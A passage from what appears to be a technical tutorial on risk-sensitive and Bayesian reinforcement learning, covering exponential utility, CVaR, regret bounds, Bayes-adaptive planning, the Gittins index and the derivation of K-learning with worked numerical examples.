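u²/2 + m²/(2(1 − γ)) + a constant.

Risk aversion therefore multiplies the penalty for aiming away from zero by 1/(1 − γ), and the best control is u = −x₀/(2 − γ). The risk-neutral controller (γ = 0) cancels half of x₀, a risk-averse controller with γ = 0.5 cancels two thirds, and a risk-seeking controller with γ = −1 cancels only a third and relies on the noise to reduce the rest.

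The risk-averse controller's cost becomes infinite at γ = 1. The Gaussian density of a disturbance w falls as exp(−w²/2), but the exponential utility weights it by exp(γw²/2), so when γ ≥ 1 their product no longer shrinks as w grows. Every control then has infinite cost, and the controller has no basis for choosing between them. Moehle calls this "neurotic breakdown".

Over longer horizons, breakdown occurs at a smaller γ. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Xu, Gao and He, 2024) gives the general solution, which requires I − γP to stay positive definite at every step, where P is the matrix of the quadratic cost still to come. In the example, adding a second step of the same kind lowers the limit on γ from 1 to 0.59, and the limit approaches 0.5 as the number of steps grows. More noise also lowers the limit. For a fixed sequence of controls, *On the Convergence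 of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (Roulet, Fazel and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact threshold, which is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise.

A risk-seeking controller does not break down in this example because the cost cannot fall below zero. When payoffs have no upper limit, its objective can become infinitely good, which is the opposite failure, called "euphoric breakdown". For example, a reward of w² has a mean of 1 but an infinite certainty equivalent for any β of at least 0.5.

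### Conditional value-at-risk

The exponential utility takes account of the whole distribution of returns. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad end. At level α, it is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In symbols,

CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { η − E[max(η − R, 0)]/α },

and the best η is the return that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, like many authors in finance, state it as a loss, with the opposite sign.

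At α = 0.2, staying in camp has a CVaR of 2, while walking and climbing both have a CVaR of 1, because each returns 1 at least a fifth of the time. At α = 0.5, walking's CVaR rises to 2.2, and walking is the best choice. The agent switches from staying in camp to walking at α = 0.4.

CVaR protects against rare bad outcomes without discouraging good ones. If the summit's reward rose from 6 to 600, the CVaR of climbing would still be 1 for any α up to 0.75. An agent that maximises the mean minus a multiple of the variance would give climbing a lower score after the improvement if the multiple were large enough. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) nevertheless prefer variance for manufacturing in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, because engineers there want consistent products, so a deviation in either direction is a problem.

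CVaR has a computational drawback. Liang and Luo (2022) point out in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* that the best policy can depend on the agent's history as well as its present state. An agent that has already had bad luck in an episode may be in the worst fraction α whatever it does next, or may still be able to escape it. CVaR is also calculated from the agent's own probabilities, so if the agent doesn't know the probability of a disaster, CVaR gives it no incentive to find out.

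### The cost of learning under an exponential objective

Fei and colleagues dropped the assumption that the agent knows the transition probabilities but kept the exponential objective. They measured regret in certainty equivalents instead of mean returns. With rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of L steps, the regret bounds for their two algorithms grow like √T in the total number of steps T, up to logarithmic factors, but also contain a factor exponential in |β|L². They gave a lower bound with a factor of (e^{|β|L/2} − 1)/|β|, which would make some exponential dependence on |β|L unavoidable.

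Liang and Luo say the proof of that lower bound contains errors. They proved a weaker bound for risk-seeking agents, with L/6 in the exponent instead of L/2. Later algorithms, including their own, reduced the factor in the upper bound to about e^{|β|L}. The corrected lower bound is still exponential, but the exact size of the exponential factor remained open.

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, settled a closely related question, which is how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best. With S states and A actions, the answer is of order

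(e^{|β|L} − 1)/β² × SAL/ε²

in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors and for small ε. The best earlier guarantee had e^{2|β|L}. For β = 1 and L = 10, this reduces the exponential factor from about 485 million to 22,000.

An example with a rare jackpot shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose β = 1 and one action gives a return of 10 with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and nothing otherwise. Its mean is 0.0005, but its certainty equivalent is log 2 = 0.69. If the jackpot were twice as likely, the certainty equivalent would be log 3 = 1.10. To choose well, the agent has to tell these two probabilities apart, and it will wait about 22,000 episodes on average to see the jackpot once. Essakine and Vernade built their hard cases this way, making success rare for risk-seeking agents and failure rare for risk-averse ones.

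The horizon matters only because it limits an episode's total reward. Essakine and Vernade replace L in the exponent with the largest return possible in the MDP. If a ten-step task gives a reward of at most 1, and only at the end, the exponential factor falls from 22,000 to 2.7. On a small test problem with eight states, a version of their algorithm that keeps playing had lower regret than earlier algorithms, and its advantage grew with β.

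Risk-seeking over outcomes thus makes learning harder, at least in the worst case, because the agent's preferences depend on events it seldom observes. It also doesn't replace exploration. The algorithms of Fei and colleagues still need a separate bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried, whether β is positive or negative. For a risk-averse agent, the algorithm subtracts the bonus from its estimate of E exp(βR), which raises the action's value because β is negative. An agent can therefore be averse to randomness in its returns and still be optimistic about actions it has seldom tried.

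Noise sometimes helps an agent learn. Xu and colleagues studied a risk-averse controller that does not know its linear system and always acts on its best current estimate. If the optimal control rule varies enough over the episode, the regret of this greedy controller grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The controller benefits from noise despite being averse to it, because the noise keeps moving the system to new states, which reveal how the system responds. Without that condition on the control rule, they had the controller add random variation to its actions, and the regret grew like the square root of the number of episodes.

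### Why a taste for noise is not exploration

As the earlier example of option C, the known fair coin, showed, an agent with utility over outcomes will give up expected reward for noise. At τ = 1 it prefers the coin to a sure 0.55, so its regret under the ordinary objective grows by 0.05 per round indefinitely. Regret also grows linearly for the greedy agent that never leaves camp.

Now suppose the coin is fair but the agent starts with no idea of its bias, and τ = 0.5. Under utility over outcomes, a flip is worth 0.72 both before the agent has tried the coin and after any number of flips that split evenly. Under utility over models, a flip is initially worth 0.58, so the agent tries the coin instead of taking the sure reward of 0.55. After two heads and two tails, a flip is worth 0.54, and the agent switches to the sure reward.

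Research on curiosity faces a similar difficulty, the noisy-television problem. An agent that earns a bonus for every observation it fails to predict will watch a screen of random images indefinitely, because each image is as surprising as the last. Random images add no variance to the return, so an agent with utility over outcomes would ignore the television, but it would get stuck at a slot machine. Both agents treat unpredictability as a sign that there is something to learn, even when there isn't.

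The same problem appeared in distributional reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the whole distribution of the return instead of just its mean. Mavrin and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, showed on a bandit problem that using the spread of this distribution as an exploration bonus fails. The learned spread mixes uncertainty about the network's parameters with the intrinsic randomness of the rewards, and that randomness never goes away.

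Their remedy has two parts. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + cₜ σ₊(s, a),

where cₜ is a multiplier that shrinks over time and σ₊ measures the spread of the upper part of the distribution only. The upper part matters when returns are skewed, since a long tail of bad outcomes is no reason to try an action. On the bandit problem, the shrinking multiplier did much better than the plain bonus.

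The shrinking multiplier cₜ limits how long noise can mislead the agent, but it does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The fair coin's payoff has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the bonus uses this full spread, for simplicity, and cₜ falls like √(log t / t), the agent prefers the coin to a sure 0.55 for about 650 rounds. After that it stops preferring the coin, but the multiplier has shrunk equally for every other action, including any that the agent has barely tried. An action whose rewards are steady but still unknown to the agent gets little bonus at any stage. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) kept this design and explored more efficiently by estimating the distribution more accurately, but a better estimate of the return's variance still includes the noise.

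In *Pitfall of Optimism*, Cho and colleagues (2023) criticised such bonuses for always favouring high variance. This leads an agent to collect most of its data from noisy actions, which can bias what it learns. Their agent instead draws its attitude to risk at random, so it is sometimes risk-seeking and sometimes risk-averse, and it narrows the range over time until it is risk-neutral. It therefore doesn't consistently favour noisy actions. However, it still has no measure of what it doesn't know, so it varies its behaviour without targeting areas where data are missing.

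More recent work uses the spread of returns for the opposite purpose. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) subtracts a multiple of the one-step aleatoric spread from the value estimates to correct overestimation, which arises because a policy that picks actions with high estimated values favors actions whose values are overestimated. Earlier methods based this correction on the disagreement within an ensemble, a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Özalp argues that this is a poor choice because it steers the agent away from unfamiliar actions, which it ought to try. One network with the aleatoric correction performed competitively with these methods while using less computation. This result supports the correction, but the experiments did not isolate its effect on exploration.

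Panda and colleagues show that the reverse confusion can also occur. They want to penalise the variance of the return. One version of their method estimates it from the disagreement among several tables of action values, each learning from a random half of the data. Noisier returns increase this disagreement, but if the learning rate falls to zero in the usual way, the tables converge and the penalty vanishes, even though the returns remain just as noisy. Early in training, the agent is therefore partly avoiding what it has not yet learned. In a case study of superconductor manufacturing, another version, which measures how much a single table has fluctuated over time, still reduced the standard deviation of the episode return by 63%.

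## Why a risk-neutral agent can still explore

A risk-neutral agent that takes its own future learning into account will explore whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than the agent gives up by exploring. The greedy agent that never leaves camp is also risk-neutral, but it stays there because it plans as if it will never learn anything new.

### A safe option and an unknown one

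Suppose an agent chooses between two options in each of T rounds. The safe option gives a reward of 0.5 every round. The unknown option gives either 1 every round, with probability 0.4, or 0 every round, so the agent can tell which by trying it once.

The greedy agent compares averages. The unknown option is worth 0.4 a round and the safe one 0.5, so the agent takes the safe option every time and collects 0.5T. The alternative is to try the unknown option first, stay with it if it pays, and otherwise switch. This collects T with probability 0.4 and 0.5(T − 1) with probability 0.6, for an average of

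0.4T + 0.6 × 0.5(T − 1) = 0.7T − 0.3.

That beats 0.5T whenever T is 2 or more. Over ten rounds, the agent that tries the unknown option averages 6.7 and the greedy agent gets 5.

The calculation uses only the expected total reward, with no utility function. It also treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently without any special rule. If the second option gave a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.4 in each round, similar to option C earlier, the best plan would be to take the safe option in every round.

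### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

To plan for what it will learn, an agent has to treat its belief as part of the state. Duff studied this formulation in *Optimal learning* (2002) under the name Bayes-adaptive MDP. In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, Duff and Barto trace the idea to work by Bellman and Kalaba in 1959.

Each state of a Bayes-adaptive MDP is a pair (s, b), where s is the ordinary state and b is the agent's posterior. After an action, the agent receives a reward r, moves to s′ and updates b to b′ by Bayes' rule. The Bellman equation becomes

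Qₗ(s, b, a) = E_b[r + Vₗ₊₁(s′, b′)], with Vₗ(s, b) = maxₐ Qₗ(s, b, a),

where E_b averages over rewards and next states, using the probabilities that the agent assigns to them under b. The new MDP has no unknown parameters, since b supplies all the probabilities. In principle, the agent can therefore solve it by working backwards, as in the camp and ridge example.

In the two-round version of the safe-or-unknown problem, the last round is worth 1 if the agent knows that the unknown option pays, and 0.5 otherwise. Taking the safe option first gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Trying the unknown option first gives 0.4 + (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 1.1. If the agent used its original belief b instead of the updated belief b′ in the second term, the unknown option would be worth 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the agent would choose the safe one. It would then be planning with a fixed belief, in what *EUBRL* (2025) calls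 the mean MDP. Duff and Barto quote a 1965 warning about the resulting trap, which keeps the greedy agent in camp.

A policy that solves the Bayes-adaptive MDP is called Bayes-optimal, and it has the highest expected return under the prior. It also has the lowest Bayesian regret, because the return of an agent that knew the true MDP does not depend on what the learning agent does. In the example, a fully informed agent would have an expected return of 0.7T, so the Bayes-optimal agent's total regret is 0.3 for any T of at least 2, while the greedy agent's is 0.2T.

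The Bayes-optimal agent's early returns are often poor. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who brakes a few times to find out how slippery the track is, which makes the first episode slower.

A Bayes-optimal agent also does not always end up with the best policy. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes a caterpillar that can either eat the weed it is on or spend energy visiting a bush that offers a 10% chance of better food. If the caterpillar discounts the future heavily, it should stay on the weed, so it never finds out whether the bush is better. The same can happen in the safe-or-unknown problem if it continues forever and each reward counts for γ times the one before. Trying the unknown option is then worthwhile only if γ is above 1/3. With a lower γ, the agent always takes the safe option, even if the unknown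 one would have given twice the reward.

### Information as a means to reward

A trial of the unknown option pays 0.4 on average, 0.1 less than the known option. The information it provides raises the average payoff of every later round from 0.5 to 0.7. The value of the information is therefore 0.2(T − 1), which is zero if no rounds remain after the trial. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005) explain in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* that the Bayesian agent values a reduction in uncertainty only for the reward it may bring.

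Suppose an epistemic risk-seeker applies the exponential utility to the next round only, with τ = 1. It then values the unknown option at log(0.4e + 0.6) = 0.523, prefers it to the safe 0.5, and tries it. If T is 2 or more, the Bayes-optimal agent does the same. But the risk-seeker also tries it when T = 1 and the information is useless, losing 0.1 on average. At τ = 2 it makes the opposite mistake, valuing the unknown option at 0.461 and never trying it, even with a thousand rounds ahead.

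The Bayes-optimal agent values information because it helps the agent earn reward, whereas the risk-seeker has a built-in preference for epistemic uncertainty that substitutes for that value. Wang and colleagues say that simple exploration rules, such as adding a confidence interval to each estimate, use uncertainty "as a proxy for lookahead", and the same description fits epistemic risk-seeking.

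The proxy works better if the agent applies its utility to the total payoff over all remaining rounds. At τ = 1.5, an agent choosing between the unknown option in every round and the safe option in every round picks the unknown one exactly when T is 2 or more. The premium depends on the horizon because multiplying the payoff by T has the same effect as dividing τ by T, so the agent is more risk-seeking in each round when more rounds are left. Discounting weakens risk-seeking at later steps for the same reason.

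However, a value of τ that suits one problem may not suit another. Let k be the odds against the unknown option giving a reward, so k = 1.5 in the example. Trying the option is worthwhile if more than k rounds remain, but the risk-seeker tries it if more than 2τ log k rounds remain. Because log k grows more slowly than k, the risk-seeker tries very unlikely options when too few rounds remain. If the unknown option gives a reward with probability 0.01, then k = 99 and trying it is worthwhile only with at least 100 rounds left. At τ = 1.5, the risk-seeker tries it with 14 rounds left, at an average loss of 0.425.

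Another substitute, the value of perfect information, estimates the value of information directly. Dearden and colleagues proposed it for reinforcement learning in 1999. It is the expected gain from learning an action's exact value, which for the unknown option is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 per round. The agent adds this to the action's mean and gets 0.6, so this agent also tries the unknown option in the last round. The rule overestimates the value of information here because it assumes the agent can learn the action's value before choosing. Wang and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper bound on the value of one step of exploration.

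Looking only one step ahead can also make useful information seem worthless. Suppose an agent chooses each round between a sure reward of 0.7 and flipping a coin of unknown bias that gives 1 for heads, with a Beta(1, 1) prior. One head raises the coin's mean only to 0.667, so no single flip can change the agent's choice, but two heads raise it to 0.75. If more than fifteen rounds remain, flipping up to twice and staying with the coin only after two heads has a higher expected total reward than always taking the 0.7.

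Lidayan and colleagues argue that many exploration bonuses help because common algorithms ignore the value of information, and that bonuses mislead the agent when they match that value poorly, as with the noisy television. They propose a bonus of γφ(h′) − φ(h), where φ is a score for the history h so far and h′ is the history one step later. If φ is bounded, the discounted bonuses cancel over a long run except for the starting term. The total bonus is then the same whatever the agent does, so it can guide learning without changing which behaviour is best. A permanent preference for uncertainty lacks this property, as the trial at T = 1 shows.

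### The Gittins index

Discounted bandit problems with independent arms, where an arm's state changes only when the agent plays it, have an exact uncertainty premium that doesn't require planning over all the arms at once. The Gittins index of an arm is the sure payment per round that would leave the agent indifferent between taking it from now on and playing the arm at least once, with the option to switch to the payment later. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, prove that a policy is optimal if and only if it always plays an arm with the highest index. Each index depends only on its own arm, so a problem with a hundred arms splits into a hundred single-arm problems.

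For the unknown option, the index s solves

0.4/(1 − γ) + 0.6γs/(1 − γ) = s/(1 − γ), which gives s = 0.4/(1 − 0.6γ).

On the left, the option either yields a reward of 1 forever or yields 0 once, after which the agent takes s. The table compares the index with the option's mean of 0.4 and gives the τ at which a one-step risk-seeker would assign the option a value equal to the index.

| Discount factor γ | Gittins index | Premium over the mean | Equivalent τ |
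|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.171 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.870 | 0.470 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.585 | 0.016 |

A more patient agent acts as if it were more risk-seeking, even though it only maximises expected reward. After one trial, the index is 1 or 0 and the premium is zero.

Scully and Terenin illustrate the same effect with a search problem. An agent holds a prize of 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2, box B contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. The agent can open both but keep only one prize. If it could open just one box, A would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But B has the higher index, 13 against 12, and opening it first gives a higher average net payoff, 11.4 against 11.3. B is the better first choice because the agent can still open A if B is empty.

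Russo relates the index to upper confidence bounds, rules that score each arm by a high but plausible value of its mean. In *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019), he considers an arm with Gaussian noise whose unknown mean has a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and standard deviation σ. As γ approaches 1, the index approaches

μ + Φ⁻¹(γ)σ,

where Φ⁻¹(γ) is the γ-quantile of the standard normal distribution. At γ = 0.99, for example, this is the value that the arm's mean has a 1% chance of exceeding.

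The proof bounds the index using two simpler agents. One learns the arm's exact mean from a single play, so its index is at least as high. The other plays the arm for a fixed number of rounds and then either commits to it or quits permanently, which gives a lower bound. As the agents become more patient, the trial can lengthen slowly enough that its effect on total reward becomes negligible, and the two indices converge.

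The convergence is slow. At γ = 0.99 the formula gives a premium of 2.33σ, but even an agent that learned the exact mean from one play would have a premium of only 1.72σ. Noise lowers the true index further, because the agent needs more plays to learn anything useful. Russo points out that upper confidence bounds don't account for this and can explore wastefully when the noise is large relative to the horizon. Utility over models has the same weakness, since its premium depends on the spread of the posterior but not on how fast more data would narrow it.

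Russo's premium is proportional to σ, while the exponential utility gives a premium of σ²/(2τ). The two are equal if τ = σ/(2Φ⁻¹(γ)), so an agent imitating the Gittins index has to lower τ as its uncertainty falls. K-learning also adjusts τ as data arrive, but it does so to control regret.

### Why exact planning is out of reach

The index theorem fails in most MDPs because an action can change the agent's state, and therefore the value of every other action. Duff and Barto proposed treating the choice in each state as a separate bandit problem, in which a round lasts until the agent returns to that state, but they had not yet tested the idea. Without such a shortcut, the agent has to plan in the full Bayes-adaptive MDP.

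Exact planning is hard because the agent can reach so many different beliefs. Duff and Barto give the example of dividing twenty flips between two coins of unknown bias. There are 4²⁰ possible histories, about a trillion, but the order of the flips doesn't matter, so with Beta priors only 10,626 distinct beliefs remain, and a computer can solve the problem exactly. An MDP with 10 states and 4 actions has up to 40²⁰ histories over twenty steps, or about 10³². Ignoring the order helps much less here, because the agent needs a separate count for each of the 400 combinations of state, action and next state. Planning with a fixed belief requires only 800 action values (10 states × 4 actions × 20 steps).

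*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) considers exact backward induction feasible only for short horizons. According to Wang and colleagues, no efficient method exists even for approximating the Bayes-optimal policy with a guarantee. This difficulty is the main argument for a substitute such as epistemic risk-seeking, where the agent can keep its belief fixed while planning and make up for the missing lookahead with a premium for epistemic uncertainty.

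### Approximate planners

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) nevertheless introduced BAMCP, an algorithm meant to approximate Bayes-optimal planning by searching a tree of possible futures. Each simulation draws one MDP from the current posterior and plays out a sequence of actions in it. Simulations reach a branch more often in MDPs where its observations are more probable, so the MDPs sampled there reflect the belief the agent would hold at that point, and BAMCP doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree.

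BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy given enough simulations, but *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) notes that it has no guarantee with a limited number. Guez and colleagues compared it with an algorithm that plans with a fixed belief and adds a bonus for seldom-tried actions. On a maze problem, BAMCP collected an average reward of 965 and the bonus algorithm 185. On a simpler problem with two loops of states, BAMCP scored 388 and the bonus algorithm 386. The benefit of lookahead therefore varies greatly between problems. BAMCP itself uses a bonus for seldom-visited branches to decide where to search.

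More recent planners use neural networks to represent the belief. *VariBASed* (De Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on many related tasks to summarise the agent's history as an approximate posterior. The agent then simulates a set of possible futures, updating the summary along each one, and learns from the actions that do well. On a gridworld with an unknown goal, increasing the search from 8 futures of one step to 32 futures of four steps significantly improved performance. On a function-optimisation problem, more simulations made performance slightly worse, possibly because the noise from a small sample had been helping the agent explore. The experiments give little evidence of how much planning itself helps, because the comparison agent without planning failed to learn, perhaps due to poor tuning.

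Other work applies the framework to new settings. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) plans with an approximate posterior for agents trained on a fixed set of data. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) looks for the policy most likely to satisfy a formal specification, such as reaching a goal without entering a forbidden area.

In *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) replace the expected value of the next state with a quantile of its posterior distribution, instead of planning over beliefs. The quantile starts low, which makes the agent cautious, and rises over time, especially for actions the agent has seldom tried. They prove that Bayesian regret grows no faster than about √T. The Bayes-optimal agent does the reverse of starting cautiously in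 the safe-or-unknown problem, where each round of delay before the trial reduces reward by 0.2 on average. Song and colleagues accept some delay because they also want to keep the agent from acting on unreliable estimates while data are scarce.

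## K-learning: turning posterior uncertainty into value

In the examples so far, someone had to choose τ by hand, and a value that suited one problem failed on another. K-learning computes τ from the agent's posterior before each episode. O'Donoghue derives the choice of τ and the agent's policy from one inequality. The derivation is easiest to follow in a bandit problem.

### An upper bound on the best arm

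Let Xₐ be the unknown average reward of arm a, with the agent's posterior as its distribution. An agent that knew all the averages would play the best arm every time and earn E maxₐ Xₐ per round, averaged over the posterior. The learning agent earns less, and the difference is its Bayesian regret for the round. An upper bound on E maxₐ Xₐ therefore gives an upper bound on regret. For any τ > 0,

E maxₐ Xₐ ≤ τ log E exp(maxₐ Xₐ/τ) ≤ τ log Σₐ E exp(Xₐ/τ) = τ log Σₐ exp(Cₐ/τ),

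where Cₐ is the certainty equivalent of Xₐ. The first inequality holds because a risk-seeking agent values a payoff at or above its mean. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. Neither requires the arms to be independent. Since the bound is valid for every τ, the agent can use the τ that makes it smallest.

If all A arms have Gaussian posteriors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the bound is σ²/2τ + τ log A. It is smallest at τ = σ/√(2 log A), where it equals σ√(2 log A). *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling* (O'Donoghue and Lattimore, 2021) recovers this standard result in the same way. For two arms, the minimized bound is 1.18σ, about twice the true expected maximum of 0.56σ. For a hundred arms, it is much closer, at 3.03σ against 2.51σ. The best τ is proportional to σ, so the premium σ²/2τ is too, as in Russo's approximation to the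 Gittins index.

### From the bound to a policy

The bound also tells the agent how to act, because of the identity

τ log Σₐ exp(Cₐ/τ) = max over π of { Σₐ π(a) Cₐ + τ H(π) }.

Here H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of the policy, which is 0 if the agent always picks the same arm and log A if it picks uniformly at random. The maximum is at the Boltzmann policy, which plays each arm with probability proportional to exp(Cₐ/τ). K-learning follows this policy, so τ is both the risk parameter and the "temperature" that sets how random the agent's choices are.

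Suppose one arm has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01, and the other has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.25. A greedy agent always plays the first arm. For K-learning, the best τ is about 0.34, which gives certainty equivalents of 0.51 and 0.67. The resulting bound on the expected maximum is 0.835, compared with a true value of 0.619. The K-learning agent plays the second arm 61% of the time, so its expected regret for the round is 0.24, compared with 0.12 for the greedy agent. In exchange for the extra regret, it learns more about the uncertain arm. If the variance of that arm later falls to 0.01 while its mean stays at 0.3, the best τ drops to about 0.11 and the agent plays it only 14% of the time.

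Thompson sampling draws one value for each arm from the posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw, so it plays each arm with the probability that the arm is the best. For the uncertain arm, this is 35% at the start. K-learning explores more than Thompson sampling, partly because it uses a single τ for both arms. O'Donoghue and Lattimore show that giving each arm its own τ tightens the bound. In this example, the bound falls to 0.755, and the agent plays the uncertain arm 46% of the time.

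### The two effects of τ

For Gaussian posteriors with means μₐ and variances σₐ², the policy maximises

Σₐ π(a)(μₐ + σₐ²/2τ) + τ H(π).

Lowering τ increases the bonus for uncertainty, while raising it puts more weight on entropy, which makes the agent choose more evenly regardless of what it knows. The table shows the two-arm example with other values of τ, and with the same τ after the second arm's variance has fallen to 0.01.

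| τ | Bonus for the uncertain arm | Bound on the expected maximum | Plays of that arm at first | Plays after its variance falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.50 | 2.80 | 100% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 88% | 27% |
| 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 61% | 36% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.16 | 48% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 7.34 | 50% | 50% |

At τ = 10 the agent chooses between the arms almost evenly at random. It gathers information but doesn't use it, so it keeps losing about 0.1 per round even after it has learned which arm is better. At τ = 0.05 it almost ignores the means. It would play the uncertain arm nearly every time even if that arm's mean were −1.5, when the arm would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being the better one.

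Setting the derivative of the bound with respect to τ to zero gives the balance between these effects:

H(π) = Σₐ π(a) σₐ²/2τ².

Multiplying both sides by τ shows that, at the best τ, the entropy term and the average bonus contribute equally to the bound (0.23 each in the example). As the agent learns, the variances shrink and the right-hand side falls, so τ has to fall too. With no uncertainty left, the best τ is zero and the agent plays the best arm. A fixed τ doesn't fall as the agent learns, which is why the agents of Eriksson and Dimitrakakis over-explored.

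### The K-value equation

In an MDP, the unknown quantity is Q⋆(s, a), the value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. It differs between possible MDPs, so it has a posterior distribution. O'Donoghue applies the exponential utility to this distribution, whereas Eriksson and Dimitrakakis applied it to the return of a single policy across all the possible MDPs. Using Q⋆ assumes that the agent will know the true MDP from the next step on, much as the value of perfect information does.

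The exact certainty equivalent of Q⋆(s, a) is usually too hard to compute, but K-learning can compute an upper bound on it by working backwards through the episode:

Kₗ(s, a) = r̄ₗ(s, a) + (σ² + (L − l)²)/(2τ nₗ(s, a)) + Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) Jₗ₊₁(s′),

Jₗ(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Kₗ(s, a)/τ).

The bars mark posterior means, J is zero after the last step, and nₗ(s, a) is the number of earlier visits plus one. In each state, the agent plays action a with probability proportional to exp(Kₗ(s, a)/τ), where K stands for knowledge.

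The derivation starts from the Bellman equation, Q⋆ = r + Σ P V⋆. By additivity, the certainty equivalent of Q⋆ is the sum of one part for the reward and one for what follows. After n visits, the reward part is at most r̄ + σ²/(2τn) if the posterior over the mean reward narrows at least as fast as a Gaussian with variance σ²/n. Here σ measures how slowly the agent learns the mean reward. Noisy rewards can make σ larger, but the bonus σ²/(2τn) still vanishes as n grows.

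The term (L − l)²/2τn accounts for the unknown transition probabilities. With rewards between 0 and 1, the values of any two next states differ by at most L − l. O'Donoghue assumes that the transition probabilities have a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. He then replaces the uncertain average Σ P V⋆ with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance (L − l)²/n. By a lemma of Osband and Van Roy, every agent with an increasing convex utility prefers the Gaussian, so the replacement can only raise the value. The Gaussian's variance is more than four times the largest that the Dirichlet distribution allows.

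After these two steps, the transition probabilities are fixed at their means, and only the values of the next states are uncertain. The certainty equivalent of the weighted average of these values is at most the weighted average of their certainty equivalents, which gives the sum over s′. The bandit inequality then bounds the certainty equivalent of the best action's value in each next state.

The sum over s′ is an ordinary average, whereas Howard and Matheson's equation has a certainty equivalent in the same place. K-learning adds a premium only through n and σ, so a bet on a coin known to be fair gets no premium.

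### How distant uncertainty reaches the first step

The greedy agent in the camp and ridge example stayed in camp because it saw only a one-in-four chance of a reward of 3 on the ridge. The table compares the greedy agent's values with the K-values for the same beliefs. The K-values are calculated with the exact certainty equivalent of the unknown reward instead of the variance formula. The best τ is about 0.33.

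| | Posterior mean | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Being on the ridge at the last step | 0.75 | 2.54 |
| Being in camp at the last step | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Walking at the first step | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Staying at the first step | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The unknown reward makes the ridge worth 2.54, and averaging over next states passes 80% of this value back to the first step. The agent therefore walks with probability 66%. It takes 1.9 episodes on average to reach the ridge and learn its reward. No uncertainty then remains, so τ falls to zero and the agent follows the best policy. The exact certainty equivalents of walking and staying are 2.14 and 2.00, so the backward recursion slightly overstates both.

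The same mechanism produces deep exploration. In a deterministic MDP, the probability of a whole sequence of actions under K-learning is proportional to exp(total/τ), where the total includes all the mean rewards and bonuses along the way. A large bonus at the end of a long path therefore makes the entire path more likely, not just the last step.

### The regret bound

In each episode, the regret is at most J₁ − V(π), where V(π) is the expected return of the agent's policy under its posterior. J₁ and V(π) satisfy recursions with the same mean rewards and transitions, so the expected rewards cancel. What remains is a sum over the steps of the episode:

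Regret ≤ E Σₗ [ τ H(πₗ) + (σ² + (L − l)²)/(2τ nₗ) ].

Entropy is at most log A, so with a fixed τ the first term adds up to at most τT log A over T steps. The second term shrinks with every visit. For each combination of step, state and action, the values of 1/n over N episodes add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is no more than 1 + log N. There are LSA combinations, so the total regret is at most

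τT log A + (σ² + L²)LSA(1 + log N)/2τ.

A large τ makes the first part grow and a small τ the second. If the agent knows T in advance, it can choose the τ that balances them. Otherwise it can lower τ over time, and O'Donoghue gives the schedule

τₜ = √( (σ² + L²)SA(1 + log t) / (4t log A) )

for episode t. With this schedule, the bonus for an action grows like √t/n, ignoring logarithms. If the agent neglects the action, n stays the same while t rises, so the bonus eventually becomes large enough to bring the agent back. The resulting theorem is

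Bayesian regret ≤ 2√( (σ² + L²)LSAT log A (1 + log(T/L)) ),

which is of order L^{3/2}√(SAT) up to logarithmic factors. It matches the best known bound for Thompson sampling under similar assumptions and exceeds the lower bound of order L√(SAT) by a factor of √L. The 2019 text puts the gap at L because it uses an older, smaller lower bound. Later papers write the K-learning bound as L√(SAT), but they count each state once per step, so the result is the same. For bandits, the bound is of order √(AT), which no algorithm can improve on by more than logarithmic factors.

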